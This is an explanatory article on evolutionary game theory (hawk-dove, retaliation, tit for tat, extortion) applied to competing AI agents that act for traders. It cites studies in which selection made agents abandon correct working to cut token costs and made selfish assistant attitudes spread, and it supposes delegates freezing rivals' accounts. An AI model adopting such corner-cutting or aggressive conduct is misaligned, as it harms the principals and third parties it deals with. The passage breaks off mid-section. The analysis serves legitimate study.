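# Selection for aggression or restraint among competing AI agents

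## What does it mean for competition to select for aggression among AI agents?

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks for people and firms, such as booking, buying, selling, negotiating and lodging claims. When many agents compete for the same things, their owners see which ones do well, copy those, and change or withdraw the rest. Over many rounds, this can make some ways of handling conflict common and others rare, without anyone having chosen the result. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of this process. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight, and social scientists have since applied it to the spread of habits and norms. It can also be used to study when competition among AI agents favours attacking first and when it favours holding back unless the other side attacks.

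Suppose that several thousand traders (the principals) each have an AI agent (a delegate) that claims delivery slots at a port. Sometimes two delegates claim the same slot. Each can attack by filing a complaint that freezes the other's account, or give way as soon as the other attacks. If only one attacks, it takes the slot. If neither attacks, they share it. If both attack, the case goes to arbitration, where one wins the slot and the other pays a penalty and loses a week's trading. Every month the traders compare results, and those who did badly copy the set-up of someone who did better. If delegates that file complaints do better slightly more often than those that don't, complaints will become common, whether or not any trader approves of them.

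A delegate's disposition is its lasting rule for behaving in conflict. Selection is the change in how common each disposition is when people tend to copy the more successful delegates and remove the less successful ones.

### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that success. Lewontin pointed out that a population will evolve whether this resemblance comes through chromosomes or through culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

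AI agents can meet all three requirements. Variation comes from different underlying models, further training and edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Unequal success takes the form of bankruptcies, cancelled subscriptions and retraining. Retraining a losing delegate counts as removal because it eliminates the disposition, even though the program survives. Inheritance is copying. A copy of a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, is exact. A rewritten prompt is a looser copy, and one user's imitation of another's general approach is looser still.

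Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up all three on purpose in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put twenty agents into a market for arithmetic answers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

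After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. In the latter, an answer initially took about 309 tokens, so a typical agent lost about 200 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. Prompts that suppressed written working survived longer, including one that began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell because language models mostly get five-digit multiplication wrong without written working. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder.

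None of these agents could have planned to cut corners, because they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts knew no more than they did. Selection can change the make-up of a population without any member intending it. If attacking became common among delegates, that alone would not show that any of them was hostile or that any developer had wanted it.

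The token market also shows that an agent's payoff can differ from the benefit to whoever it serves. In evolutionary game theory, a payoff is how much an encounter raises or lowers the chance that someone will copy or keep the agent. Customers of the arithmetic service want correct sums, but the payoff in that market was 100 units minus the length of the answer. A delegate's payoff can differ from its principal's welfare in the same way. If a trader sees the slots its delegate won but never hears about the suppliers who now refuse to deal, losing those suppliers does not affect the delegate's payoff.

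A trend in a population may not be caused by selection. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version of the experiment, which kept the copying and rewriting but made removals random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone tends to produce prompts that call for more working. A population of delegates could likewise become more or less aggressive because of how people make new versions, even without competition.

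Competition can select for aggression even when success only loosely determines which strategies are copied. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant defined by one of three models and one of two attitudes, selfish or collective. The assistants played games in which restraint benefits the whole group but each player gains individually by grabbing. After each generation, every user compared earnings with one other user, picked at random, and might adopt that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was 50% when their earnings were equal and rose to only about 73% at the largest possible gap in the other user's favour. Each imitator then drew a new strategy of the same type instead of inheriting the one that had produced those earnings. Yet when the assistants played in groups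 of 64, selfish attitudes spread to between 81% and 91% of the population, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%), total welfare settled between 4% and 23% in these groups, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four.

People disagree about whether real markets for AI agents resemble natural selection closely enough for such results to apply. The theory below assumes that the three requirements are met.

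### A puzzle about animals

The standard model of selection for aggression began with the question of why many animals fight in ways that limit injury. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. These limits need explaining because winners gain mates and territory, which might be expected to favor animals that fight to kill.

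The accepted explanation for restraint in animal fights, associated with the biologist Julian Huxley, was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) thought this could not be the whole explanation. Selection between groups is effective only in special circumstances, and within a group, an animal that fights harder and wins leaves more offspring, even if this harms the species. An adequate explanation therefore had to show that restraint benefits the individual.

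Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, recounts that George Price submitted a manuscript on retaliation among animals to the journal *Nature* in 1970. John Maynard Smith saw its merits but could not recommend it because it was far too long. He then spent three months in Chicago turning the idea into a formal theory. While writing it up, he discovered that Price had never published, so he contacted Price after returning to London, and they wrote the paper together. Until then, game theory had been about players who calculate; its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had first meant to call their 1944 book "Theory of Rational Behaviour". Maynard Smith and Price kept the mathematics but dropped the assumption that players calculate. Their players carry a strategy and leave more or fewer copies of it.

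Dropping the calculating player also removed an old difficulty in applying game theory to people, which is how to put money, injury and death on one scale of preference. Maynard Smith (1974) observed in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that animals already have such a scale, because a meal and a wound can both be measured by their effect on reproduction. Delegates have one too, because winning a slot and being suspended for a week can both be measured by their effect on whether people keep or copy the delegate.

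In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, awarding 60 points for a win and deducting 100 for a serious injury. Their Hawk always used dangerous tactics and kept fighting until it was injured or its opponent retreated. Their Mouse never used dangerous tactics and retreated at once from an opponent that did. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse averaged +19.5, so Mice could spread. Hawks could also spread in a population made up almost entirely of Mice, where a Hawk averaged 80 points and a Mouse averaged 29.

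### The hawk-dove game

Later writers simplified this to two dispositions and two numbers, and renamed the Mouse a Dove. A Hawk always attacks and fights until it wins or is injured, while a Dove never attacks and withdraws if attacked. V is the value of the contested prize, and C is the cost of losing a fight. The table below shows the payoffs given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), with figures added for V = 4 and C = 10.

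| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

The top left entry, −3, is an average, because two Hawks are equally strong and each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10. The other entries follow from the rules. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, the Dove leaves unhurt but with nothing, and two Doves share the prize.

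Neither disposition is better in itself. Among Doves it pays to be a Hawk (4 against 2), and among Hawks it pays to be a Dove (0 against −3). Whichever is rare does well and spreads, and the population settles where the two earn the same. Let h be the share of Hawks, and suppose that delegates meet at random. Then

- a Hawk earns on average −3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 7h
- a Dove earns on average 0h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h

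These are equal when 5h = 2, so h = 0.4. The same steps with V and C in place of the numbers give h = V/C. In the port, selection would therefore move the population to 40% Hawks and keep it there.

At that point every delegate, Hawk or Dove, earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 per encounter. If all were Doves, each would earn 2, so selection has left even the Hawks two fifths worse off. The loss comes entirely from fights. One or both delegates always get the prize, but when both are Hawks, as in a share h² of meetings, they lose C between them. The average payoff per delegate is therefore V/2 − h²C/2, which is highest when there are no Hawks. That state does not last, because the first Hawk to appear earns 4 while everyone else earns 2.

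The cost of losing has an effect that may seem backwards. Keep the prize at 4 and vary C:

| Cost of losing (C) | Stable share of Hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 1.0 |

Reducing the penalty for defeat, C, from 20 to 5 lowers everyone's average payoff, because the extra fights do more harm than the milder penalties prevent. The average payoff falls to zero when C equals V.

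When V exceeds C, as in the last row, selection removes the Doves altogether. A Hawk earns 1 against another Hawk, where a Dove would earn 0, and 4 against a Dove, where a Dove would earn 2, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. Once only Hawks remain, each earns 1, though each would earn 2 if all were Doves. The payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but all do worse when all defect.

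These costs affect selection only to the extent that they affect copying, so the payoffs that drive copying can differ greatly from the principals' welfare. Suppose that losing a fight costs a principal 10, but traders attribute only half of that to the delegate when they decide which set-up to copy. Selection then acts as if C = 5 and takes the population to 80% Hawks. Because the principals still bear the full cost, their true average payoff is 2 − 0.64 × 5 = −1.2 per encounter, and they would have done better never to send a delegate.

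### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population uses it, no rare alternative does better. To make this exact, write E(A, B) for what A earns against B. Maynard Smith considered a population in which a fraction p uses strategy I and the rest use an alternative J. On average,

- I earns p·E(I, I) + (1 − p)·E(I, J)
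- J earns p·E(J, I) + (1 − p)·E(J, J)

While J is rare, p is close to 1 and almost everything depends on how each does against I. So I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative J one of two conditions holds:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Condition 2 covers the case where J does exactly as well against I as I does. Selection then doesn't act against J, so J can become more common by chance until its users start meeting one another. Whether it keeps spreading then depends on whether I or J does better against J.

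In the running example, Dove is not an ESS because E(Hawk, Dove) = 4 is more than E(Dove, Dove) = 2. Hawk is not an ESS either, because E(Dove, Hawk) = 0 is more than E(Hawk, Hawk) = −3. A mixed strategy that attacks with probability 0.4 in each encounter is an ESS. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so condition 1 fails and the tie-break applies. Against an alternative that attacks with probability q, the mixed strategy earns 2.8 − 4q, while the alternative earns 2 − 5q² against itself. The difference, 5(q − 0.4)², is positive for every q other than 0.4.

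The stable state can thus take two forms, as Maynard Smith noted of mixed strategies. Either 40% of delegates always attack and the rest never do, or all delegates are alike and each attacks in 40% of its encounters. In both cases, 16% of meetings end in a fight. But if someone tested the delegates one at a time, most would appear harmless in the first case and none would in the second.

A game can have more than one ESS, and the one a population reaches then depends on its initial mix of strategies. Some games have no ESS. One always exists when there are only two basic strategies, but with three the population can cycle among them, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice loses to another.

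### How shares change over time

The two ESS conditions describe a resting point and leave out the path to it. Replicator dynamics supplies the path. If x is the share of a strategy, π its current average payoff and π̄ the average over the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(π − π̄)

In the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978, a strategy that earns more than the average grows and one that earns less shrinks, at a rate proportional to the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a version that also divides by average fitness, which alters the speed of change but not its direction.

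For the running example the equation becomes dh/dt = h(1 − h)(2 − 5h). When Hawks are 1% of the population, they earn 3.93 against the Doves' 1.98 and multiply quickly. At 90%, Hawks earn −2.3 against 0.2 and decline. The Hawk share moves to 40% from any mixed starting point. Because of the factor h, the rate of change is zero when there are no Hawks, so a population of pure Doves keeps its payoff of 2 until a Hawk appears, which takes a mutation among animals but only one edited prompt among delegates. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the same dynamics to three types of agent running on the language model Kimi-K2, to see which would survive in the long run.

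Replicator dynamics assumes a population so large that luck cancels out, but luck still matters with ten or fifty delegates. The usual model for small populations is the Moran process, which *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes step by step. In a population of fixed size N, the model repeatedly picks one member to copy, with better odds for members with higher payoffs, and the copy replaces a member drawn at random. Because payoffs can be negative (two Hawks earn −3 each) and odds cannot, the model first converts each payoff π into a positive fitness, commonly e^(βπ), where β sets how strongly payoffs matter compared with luck.

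One Hawk among nine Doves earns 4 per encounter, while each Dove earns about 1.8. With β = 0.1, the number of Hawks rises to two in the next step with a probability of about 11% and falls to zero with a probability of about 9%. The Hawk is therefore only slightly more likely to multiply than to vanish, even though it earns more than twice as much as each Dove. If payoffs made no difference, a single newcomer's descendants would take over the population with probability 1/N, here one in ten. This is the usual benchmark for whether selection favours a newcomer. Without new variants, a finite population eventually becomes all Hawk or all Dove by chance instead of staying at 40% Hawks, though this can take an extremely long time in a large population. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Moran process to select among strategies in populations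 of language-model agents.

### From animals to delegates

The hawk-dove game explains limited fighting without appealing to the good of the species. When the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize, Hawks meet each other too often to take over. When the harm is more than twice that value, individual advantage is enough to keep most animals restrained. The same reasoning does not guarantee that the result is good for anyone. Maynard Smith made this point about a different contest, in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The stable behaviour there also wastes more than the behaviour that would evolve if selection acted on groups.

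Jansson (2026) explains in *Modelling cultural evolution* that if an assumption produces a pattern in a model, the assumption is sufficient for the pattern, but something else may be producing it in the world. The hawk-dove game shows that copying the successful is sufficient to keep 40% of a population attacking, which leaves the whole population worse off. Whether AI delegates at a real port would end up there is not settled by the game, because it depends on whether they meet at random, are evenly matched, and can recognise a Hawk before the contest starts, and on whether an opening attack can settle the matter before the other side can move.

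The least realistic assumption may be that a Dove never fights back. A Hawk can take the whole prize from a Dove at no risk, and that gain of 4 is the only reason Hawks can start to spread among Doves. Against a delegate that held back at first but fought once attacked, a Hawk would get −3 instead.

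## Does fighting back when attacked stop aggressors from spreading?

A Retaliator behaves as a Dove until the other side attacks, then fights back as a Hawk. In the running example (V = 4, C = 10), two Retaliators share the prize and earn 2 each. A Hawk among them earns −3 from every encounter, so nobody copies it and it disappears. Fighting back thus stops aggressors from spreading if most of the population does it. Whether most will keep doing so is much less certain, because when nobody attacks, a delegate that would never fight back earns as much as one that would.

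### The 1973 simulation

The simulation by Maynard Smith and Price included five strategies, among them the Retaliator, the Hawk and the Mouse (later called the Dove). Animals took turns, and on each turn an animal could use a conventional tactic, such as wrestling in snakes, use a dangerous one, such as biting, or retreat and end the contest. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreated. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost 2 for each scratch (an opponent's dangerous move that did it no serious harm). Animals that escaped serious injury also gained up to 20 points if the contest ended early.

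The strategies besides Hawk and Mouse were these:

- A Bully attacks an opponent that has not attacked it. If the opponent hits back, the Bully reverts to conventional tactics, and if the opponent attacks again, it retreats.
- A Retaliator uses conventional tactics and answers each dangerous move with one of its own.
- A Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that about one time in twenty it attacks without provocation. It stops if the opponent hits back and carries on if the opponent doesn't.

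The table gives the average points that the strategy in each row earned against the strategy in each column.

| | Hawk | Bully | Prober-Retaliator | Retaliator | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.9 | −18.1 | 80.0 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 80.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

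When almost everyone in a population uses one strategy, that strategy's column shows which strategy would do best there. The Hawk and Mouse columns show that Bullies can invade both of those populations, and that Hawks and Mice can invade each other's. Among Bullies, a Hawk earns 74.6 and a Bully earns 41.5. Among Retaliators, no strategy earns more than the Retaliator's 29.0, and the Hawk earns the least, at −18.1. The Prober-Retaliator is almost the best strategy in its own population, where it earns 21.9 and a Retaliator earns 23.1.

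In the Hawk column, a Retaliator scores −22.3, the worst of the five, because it fights every Hawk it meets and never strikes first. A Mouse runs away and keeps nearly all of the 20 points for finishing early. Once Retaliators are common, attacking becomes a losing policy, which keeps Hawks out, but a lone Retaliator among Hawks gains nothing by fighting back.

Maynard Smith and Price expected a population to end up mostly as Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, with mutation maintaining the other types in small numbers. Unprovoked probing is an advantage only against Mice, and they calculated that Prober-Retaliators would become the main type if Mice made up more than 7% of the population. They thought real populations would always contain some Mice, since young, old and sick animals avoid fights whatever their genes. A market for delegates would probably have its own Mice, such as the delegates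 of firms that, on legal advice, forbid complaints. The general result held under moderate changes to the numbers, but not when weapons were far deadlier or when animals fought only one battle in their lives.

### The tie with Doves

Maynard Smith and Price called the Retaliator evolutionarily stable because "no other strategy does better, though Mouse does equally well". But the tie-break they gave later in the same paper also requires a Retaliator to earn more against a Mouse than another Mouse does. Both earn 29.0, so the Retaliator is not evolutionarily stable by that test.

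Doves and Retaliators also tie exactly in the running example. As long as nobody attacks, they all earn 2, whatever the mix, so the share of Doves changes only by chance (neutral drift).

Suppose that Doves have drifted up to a share d and the rest of the population are Retaliators. A Hawk that turns up takes V from each Dove it meets and gets (V − C)/2 on average from each Retaliator. It does better than the residents if

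dV + (1 − d)(V − C)/2 > V/2

Doubling both sides and collecting terms gives d(V + C) > C, so Hawks can invade once

d > C/(V + C)

With V = 4 and C = 10, the threshold is 10/14, or 71%. It rises to 83% when fights do more harm (C = 20) and falls to 56% when they do less (C = 5).

In a Moran process with equal payoffs, each change through drift is as likely to add a Dove as to remove one, and the chance that a single Dove's descendants ever number k is 1/k. Hawks can spread again once a market of 50 delegates has 36 Doves, so about one in every 36 Doves that appear among Retaliators will eventually have enough descendants for this to happen. With 5,000 delegates, the chance is about one in 3,600. But a larger market also produces more new Doves, so its size mostly delays the erosion rather than preventing it.

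By the same calculation on the 1973 table, Hawks can spread among Retaliators once Mice make up 48% of the population, Bullies at 25%, and Prober-Retaliators at 7%. Mild aggression can therefore spread at a much lower share of Mice than all-out attack can.

Besides drift, occasional Hawks work against Retaliators. A Retaliator that meets a Hawk earns −3, while a Dove steps aside and earns 0. If 1% of delegates are Hawks, Doves therefore earn an average of 0.03 more per encounter than Retaliators. The Hawks will die out because Retaliators fight back, but each wave of them leaves the population with slightly more Doves, which benefit from those fights without taking part.

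For AI delegates, being ready to fight back may also cost money. In the market that charged agents for every token, selection removed written working because it was expensive. An instruction to watch for attacks and respond to them also adds text to read and work to do, and in a peaceful market it would earn nothing. If it costs even a little, selection favours Doves directly, so they no longer need luck to spread.

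Once Doves pass the threshold and Hawks spread, Retaliators lose ground to Doves at every step. In a game with only these three dispositions, the population ends at 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, and everyone earns 1.2 on average. A Retaliator introduced into that population would earn only −3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 0, so Retaliators cannot spread again from small numbers.

### Attackers that back down

The result changes if some attackers are Bullies. Suppose that a Bully's opening attack does no harm by itself, and that the Bully gives up the prize as soon as the other side resists. When two Bullies meet, one of them backs down, and each is equally likely to do so.

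| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bully | Against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | −3 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A Bully earns | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A Retaliator earns | −3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A Retaliator scores 3 less than a Dove when it meets a Hawk and 4 more when it meets a Bully. Retaliators therefore do better than Doves if there are more than three Bullies for every four Hawks. A small, steady inflow of Hawks and Bullies in equal numbers is enough to stop Doves from spreading by random drift. At the port, the outcome would depend on how many of the delegates that file complaints drop them when they receive a counter-complaint.

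Bullies also make it possible for Retaliators to return. In the population of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, a Bully earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, twice what anyone else gets. Bullies replace the Doves, and the population moves to 40% Hawks and 60% Bullies, where everyone again earns 1.2. A Retaliator there fights everyone it meets, as a Hawk does, and earns the same 1.2. But two Retaliators that meet share the prize, whereas a Hawk that meets a Retaliator has to fight. This advantage grows as Retaliators become more common, and they take over.

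Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, described such a cycle. They applied replicator dynamics to a simplified version of the five-strategy game, with algebraic symbols in place of the 1973 point scores, and found that every mixture of Mice and Retaliators is a resting point. Random fluctuations can shift the mixture until there are enough Mice for Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators to invade, after which the population may cycle back to Retaliators. They also proved that the population never settles into a mixture of all five strategies.

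What happens in the long run depends on the value of the prize, and Schuster and colleagues distinguished three cases.

| Prize | Injury | Wasted time | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −10 | −2 | Retaliators, though Mice can drift in |
| 6 | −10 | −2 | Retaliators, though Mice can drift in |
| 4 | −10 | −6 | A stable mixture of Bullies and Retaliators |

Retaliators recover more easily when the prize outweighs the harm of an injury, as in the top row. Fighting a Hawk then earns something on average, while giving way earns nothing, so Hawks no longer wear the Retaliators down. The same holds in the port if the cost of losing falls to 2. Hawks took over completely in that case when there were no Retaliators, but now they wipe out the Doves and then lose to the Retaliators, who earn 2 against each other while a Hawk earns only 1 against them.

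The bottom row covers contests in which restraint itself is harmful. Maynard Smith pointed out in 1974 that the case for retaliation had assumed that two animals using only conventional tactics could settle a contest satisfactorily. If they display for so long that the delay harms each of them more than the prize would benefit it, both lose. In the bottom row, two Retaliators earn −1 each, and the population settles at one third Bullies and two thirds Retaliators. Mice cannot enter this population by drift. Delegates that haggle for days over a slot worth an hour's trade would be in this position, and some bullying would persist among them however reliably the others fought back.

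The cycles in the other two cases depend on exact ties, which real payoffs are unlikely to have. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman (1980) called the Retaliator only a weak attractor because of these ties. When he altered the game slightly to remove them, Retaliators became properly stable. To his surprise, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies also became stable, which he connected with the evolution of pecking orders.

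The 1973 table contains a mixture of this kind too. If 58% of the population are Hawks and 42% are Bullies, both earn about 20.4. A Mouse would earn slightly less in that population, at 19.5, while a Prober-Retaliator would earn only 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can spread. The simulation used to argue for retaliation therefore has two possible endings. A population that starts out mostly restrained can stay that way, but one that starts out with enough Hawks and Bullies may never become restrained.

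### Fighting back next time

A Retaliator fights back during the contest in which it is attacked, but this is often impossible. By the time a delegate discovers that a rival has frozen its account, the slot they were competing for may be gone. If the same two delegates will meet again, though, the one that was attacked can retaliate then.

The best-known strategy of this type is tit for tat, which holds back at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the opponent did last time. Suppose that a delegate attacks a tit-for-tat player at every meeting. It takes the whole prize the first time, a gain of 2 over sharing. From then on both attack, and it earns −3 where it could have earned 2, a loss of 5 each time. If the chance of another meeting is always w, there will be w/(1 − w) further meetings on average, so attacking pays only if

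2 > 5w/(1 − w)

that is, if w is below 2/7. Pairs at that threshold meet 1.4 times on average. When fights are this costly, even a short relationship is enough to deter constant attack, as long as the victim can recognise the attacker when it comes back.

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Experts submitted programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat, entered by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and had the highest average score in both tournaments. It never outscored an opponent head to head, because it never attacks more often than the other side. It won because it scored well against restrained opponents and did not let aggressive ones exploit it for long.

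Tit for tat has the same weakness as the Retaliator. In a population of tit-for-tat players nobody attacks first, so players that never attack earn just as much. Their numbers can drift upwards, which lets players that always attack spread. If nobody makes mistakes, no strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable, not even constant attack. A population of constant attackers can drift towards a suspicious version of tit for tat, which attacks at the first meeting and copies the opponent afterwards. These players keep fighting each other but respond to restraint. Once they are common, restrained players can spread. In simulations with a steady supply of new strategies, peaceful and aggressive periods alternate, and the overall level of cooperation depends on how long each lasts.

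### Mistakes and feuds

Suppose a tit-for-tat delegate files a complaint by accident, perhaps because it misread a timestamp. The next week its opponent retaliates, while the first delegate copies the opponent's earlier restraint and holds back. The week after that, the roles reverse. They keep taking turns attacking until another mistake either restores peace or makes both attack at once. If both attack, they fight every week until one of them holds back by mistake.

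If their relationship lasts long enough for many mistakes to occur, two such delegates spend a quarter of their time at peace, half taking turns and a quarter fighting, however rare mistakes are. In the running example, peace and taking turns both average 2 per meeting and fighting averages −3, so each delegate gets 0.75. Accurately remembering and retaliating for every attack can therefore leave delegates worse off than they would be in a population of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, where each would get 1.2.

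Forgiving some attacks is the obvious way to end feuds. Tit for two tats, which attacks only after two attacks in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. It did considerably worse than tit for tat in the second tournament, where more aggressive programs exploited its patience. Generous tit for tat ends feuds by forgiving each attack with some fixed probability. Evolving populations often move from constant defection to tit for tat and then to the generous version.

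How much a population can forgive without becoming worth exploiting depends on the payoffs. In a standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the helper loses 1 point and the other player gains 3, a population can forgive up to two thirds of offences. At the port it cannot safely forgive any. A delegate that grabs one slot and then lets its victim grab the next earns 4 over two weeks, the same as it would have earned by sharing. If the victim sometimes doesn't retaliate, the attacker earns more than that. Forgiveness is safe only where the usual reprisal leaves the attacker worse off than if it had never attacked.

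Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from mistakes without forgiving anyone. It starts by holding back, then repeats its last action if it earned at least as much as it would from sharing, and switches if it earned less. When one of two such delegates attacks by mistake, it takes the whole prize, so it attacks again. The victim earned nothing, so it switches to attacking. They fight once, both lose, and both go back to sharing.

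Win-stay, lose-shift also stops Doves from spreading by random drift. If it attacks a Dove by accident, it earns 4 and keeps attacking, so Doves do worse than the residents. Preventing Doves from accumulating keeps the population well defended. Tit for tat lacks this protection because it goes back to sharing with a Dove right after an accidental attack.

### Partners and rivals

Most of the well-known strategies for repeated games are either partners or rivals. A partner is never the first to defect. Two partners playing each other both earn the full reward for mutual restraint, and no opponent can earn more than that against a partner by playing differently. When relationships are long and cooperation is valuable enough, partners include tit for tat, generous tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift. A rival, such as constant defection, is never the first to cooperate and never earns less than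 its opponent, whatever the opponent does.

Some subtler rivals use extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can hold its gains at, say, twice its opponent's, measured from what both would get by always defecting. The opponent's best response is to cooperate every time. If it adapts to earn more, it raises the extortioner's payoff by twice as much as its own.

Extortioners can win individual pairings, but they do badly against each other, and evolving populations don't settle on extortion. Extortion tends to be a stepping stone to cooperation. Extortioners never lose to constant defectors, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Once extortioners are common, more cooperative strategies quickly replace them.

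One set of simulations began with a population of constant defectors and introduced ten million random new strategies, one at a time. Each had one probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and another after the opponent defected. Partners and near-partners are only a small share of all such strategies, but selection kept the population close to them much of the time if cooperation was very profitable, the population was large and mistakes were rare. Rivals did better in small populations, where earning more than one's neighbours can be enough. They also did better in games of only a few rounds, because no partner strategies exist when the game is too short to punish an attack.

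So a market that repeatedly matches the same delegates favours restraint backed by retaliation, while one that keeps pairing them with strangers favours rivalry. Clear records also help restraint, because they make delegates less likely to mistake an honest delay for an attack.

Experiments with people complicate this a little. When volunteers played against an unidentified computer program, an extortionate program outscored every person it faced but earned less on average than a generous one. People gave up some of their own money to avoid being treated unfairly. When they knew the opponent was a program, they cooperated as much with the extortionate one as with the generous one. If people feel no need to resist unfairness from a machine, extortion may be more profitable for AI delegates than for human negotiators. In a stylised climate negotiation, people who were not extortionate themselves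 sometimes voted for representatives who were. Principals might choose delegates in the same way.

### When someone else can punish attackers

Retaliation by individuals is a substitute for policing. *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues, 2016) uses a computer model to study when each prevails. The paper uses "honour culture" to mean one in which people retaliate to protect their reputation, even when retaliating is risky or leaves them worse off.

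They placed agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and linked each of them to 48 neighbours and, on average, one agent elsewhere. A quarter of the agents started with each of four strategies:

- Aggressive agents attack those they believe to be weaker.
- Honour agents always fight back, even against someone stronger, and occasionally start a fight.
- Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and surrender otherwise.
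- Interest agents call the police.

Both sides lost strength in a fight, and the loser lost more. An agent whose strength fell too low died, and its replacement usually took the strategy of one of its contacts. Agents could not see each other's strength, only each other's reputation for standing up to a challenge. An agent gained reputation by fighting, even if it was weaker and lost, and lost reputation by surrendering or calling for help.

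Nowak and colleagues ran 55,000 simulations, varying the chance that the police would respond effectively from 0% to 100% and the minimum strength needed to survive from 5% to 60% of the maximum. Honour agents and aggressive agents survived in large numbers only when the police were usually ineffective. When the police responded effectively more than half the time, both types became rare, and interest agents and rational agents replaced them.

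Under weak policing, the strategies rose and fell in turn. Aggressive agents spread first, then honour agents grew around the edges of their territory and displaced them. With few aggressors left, always fighting back had little use, so rational agents replaced the honour agents, and the aggressors returned. This cycle resembles that in the Retaliator game, except that here the retaliators decline through selection rather than drift.

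When Nowak and colleagues removed the honour agents from the model, only aggressive agents survived under weak policing. When they instead froze every honour agent's reputation at its starting level, honour agents almost disappeared and the aggressors took over again. Fighting back protected an agent mainly because others learned that it would fight back and left it alone. The simple Retaliator game has no such learning. A Hawk attacks every Retaliator it meets, even after being hurt by one, so Retaliators limit the spread of Hawks only by making them less likely to be copied.

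Nowak and colleagues also compared real countries and found that people have less confidence in the police and courts in countries whose constitutions use more of the language of honour. This fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if people in honour cultures simply trusted officials less.

For delegates, the closest equivalent to the police is the platform or port authority that rules on complaints. If it reliably penalises unjustified attacks, delegates don't need to be able to retaliate, and selection will tend to remove that ability. The market would then be peaceful but dependent on the authority. If enforcement later failed, the first aggressors would meet little resistance, much like the aggressive agents in the runs without honour agents.

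## When does selection favour striking first?

A Retaliator can keep Hawks out only if it can still fight after the first blow. In their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price identified two changes to their simulation that would turn its result in favour of Hawks. One was to raise the chance that a single dangerous move seriously injures the opponent from 0.10 to 0.90, which would favour what they called "Pre-emptive Strike" policies and make Hawk an evolutionarily stable strategy. The other was to penalise retreat as heavily as serious injury, as would be the case for an animal that fights only once in its life.

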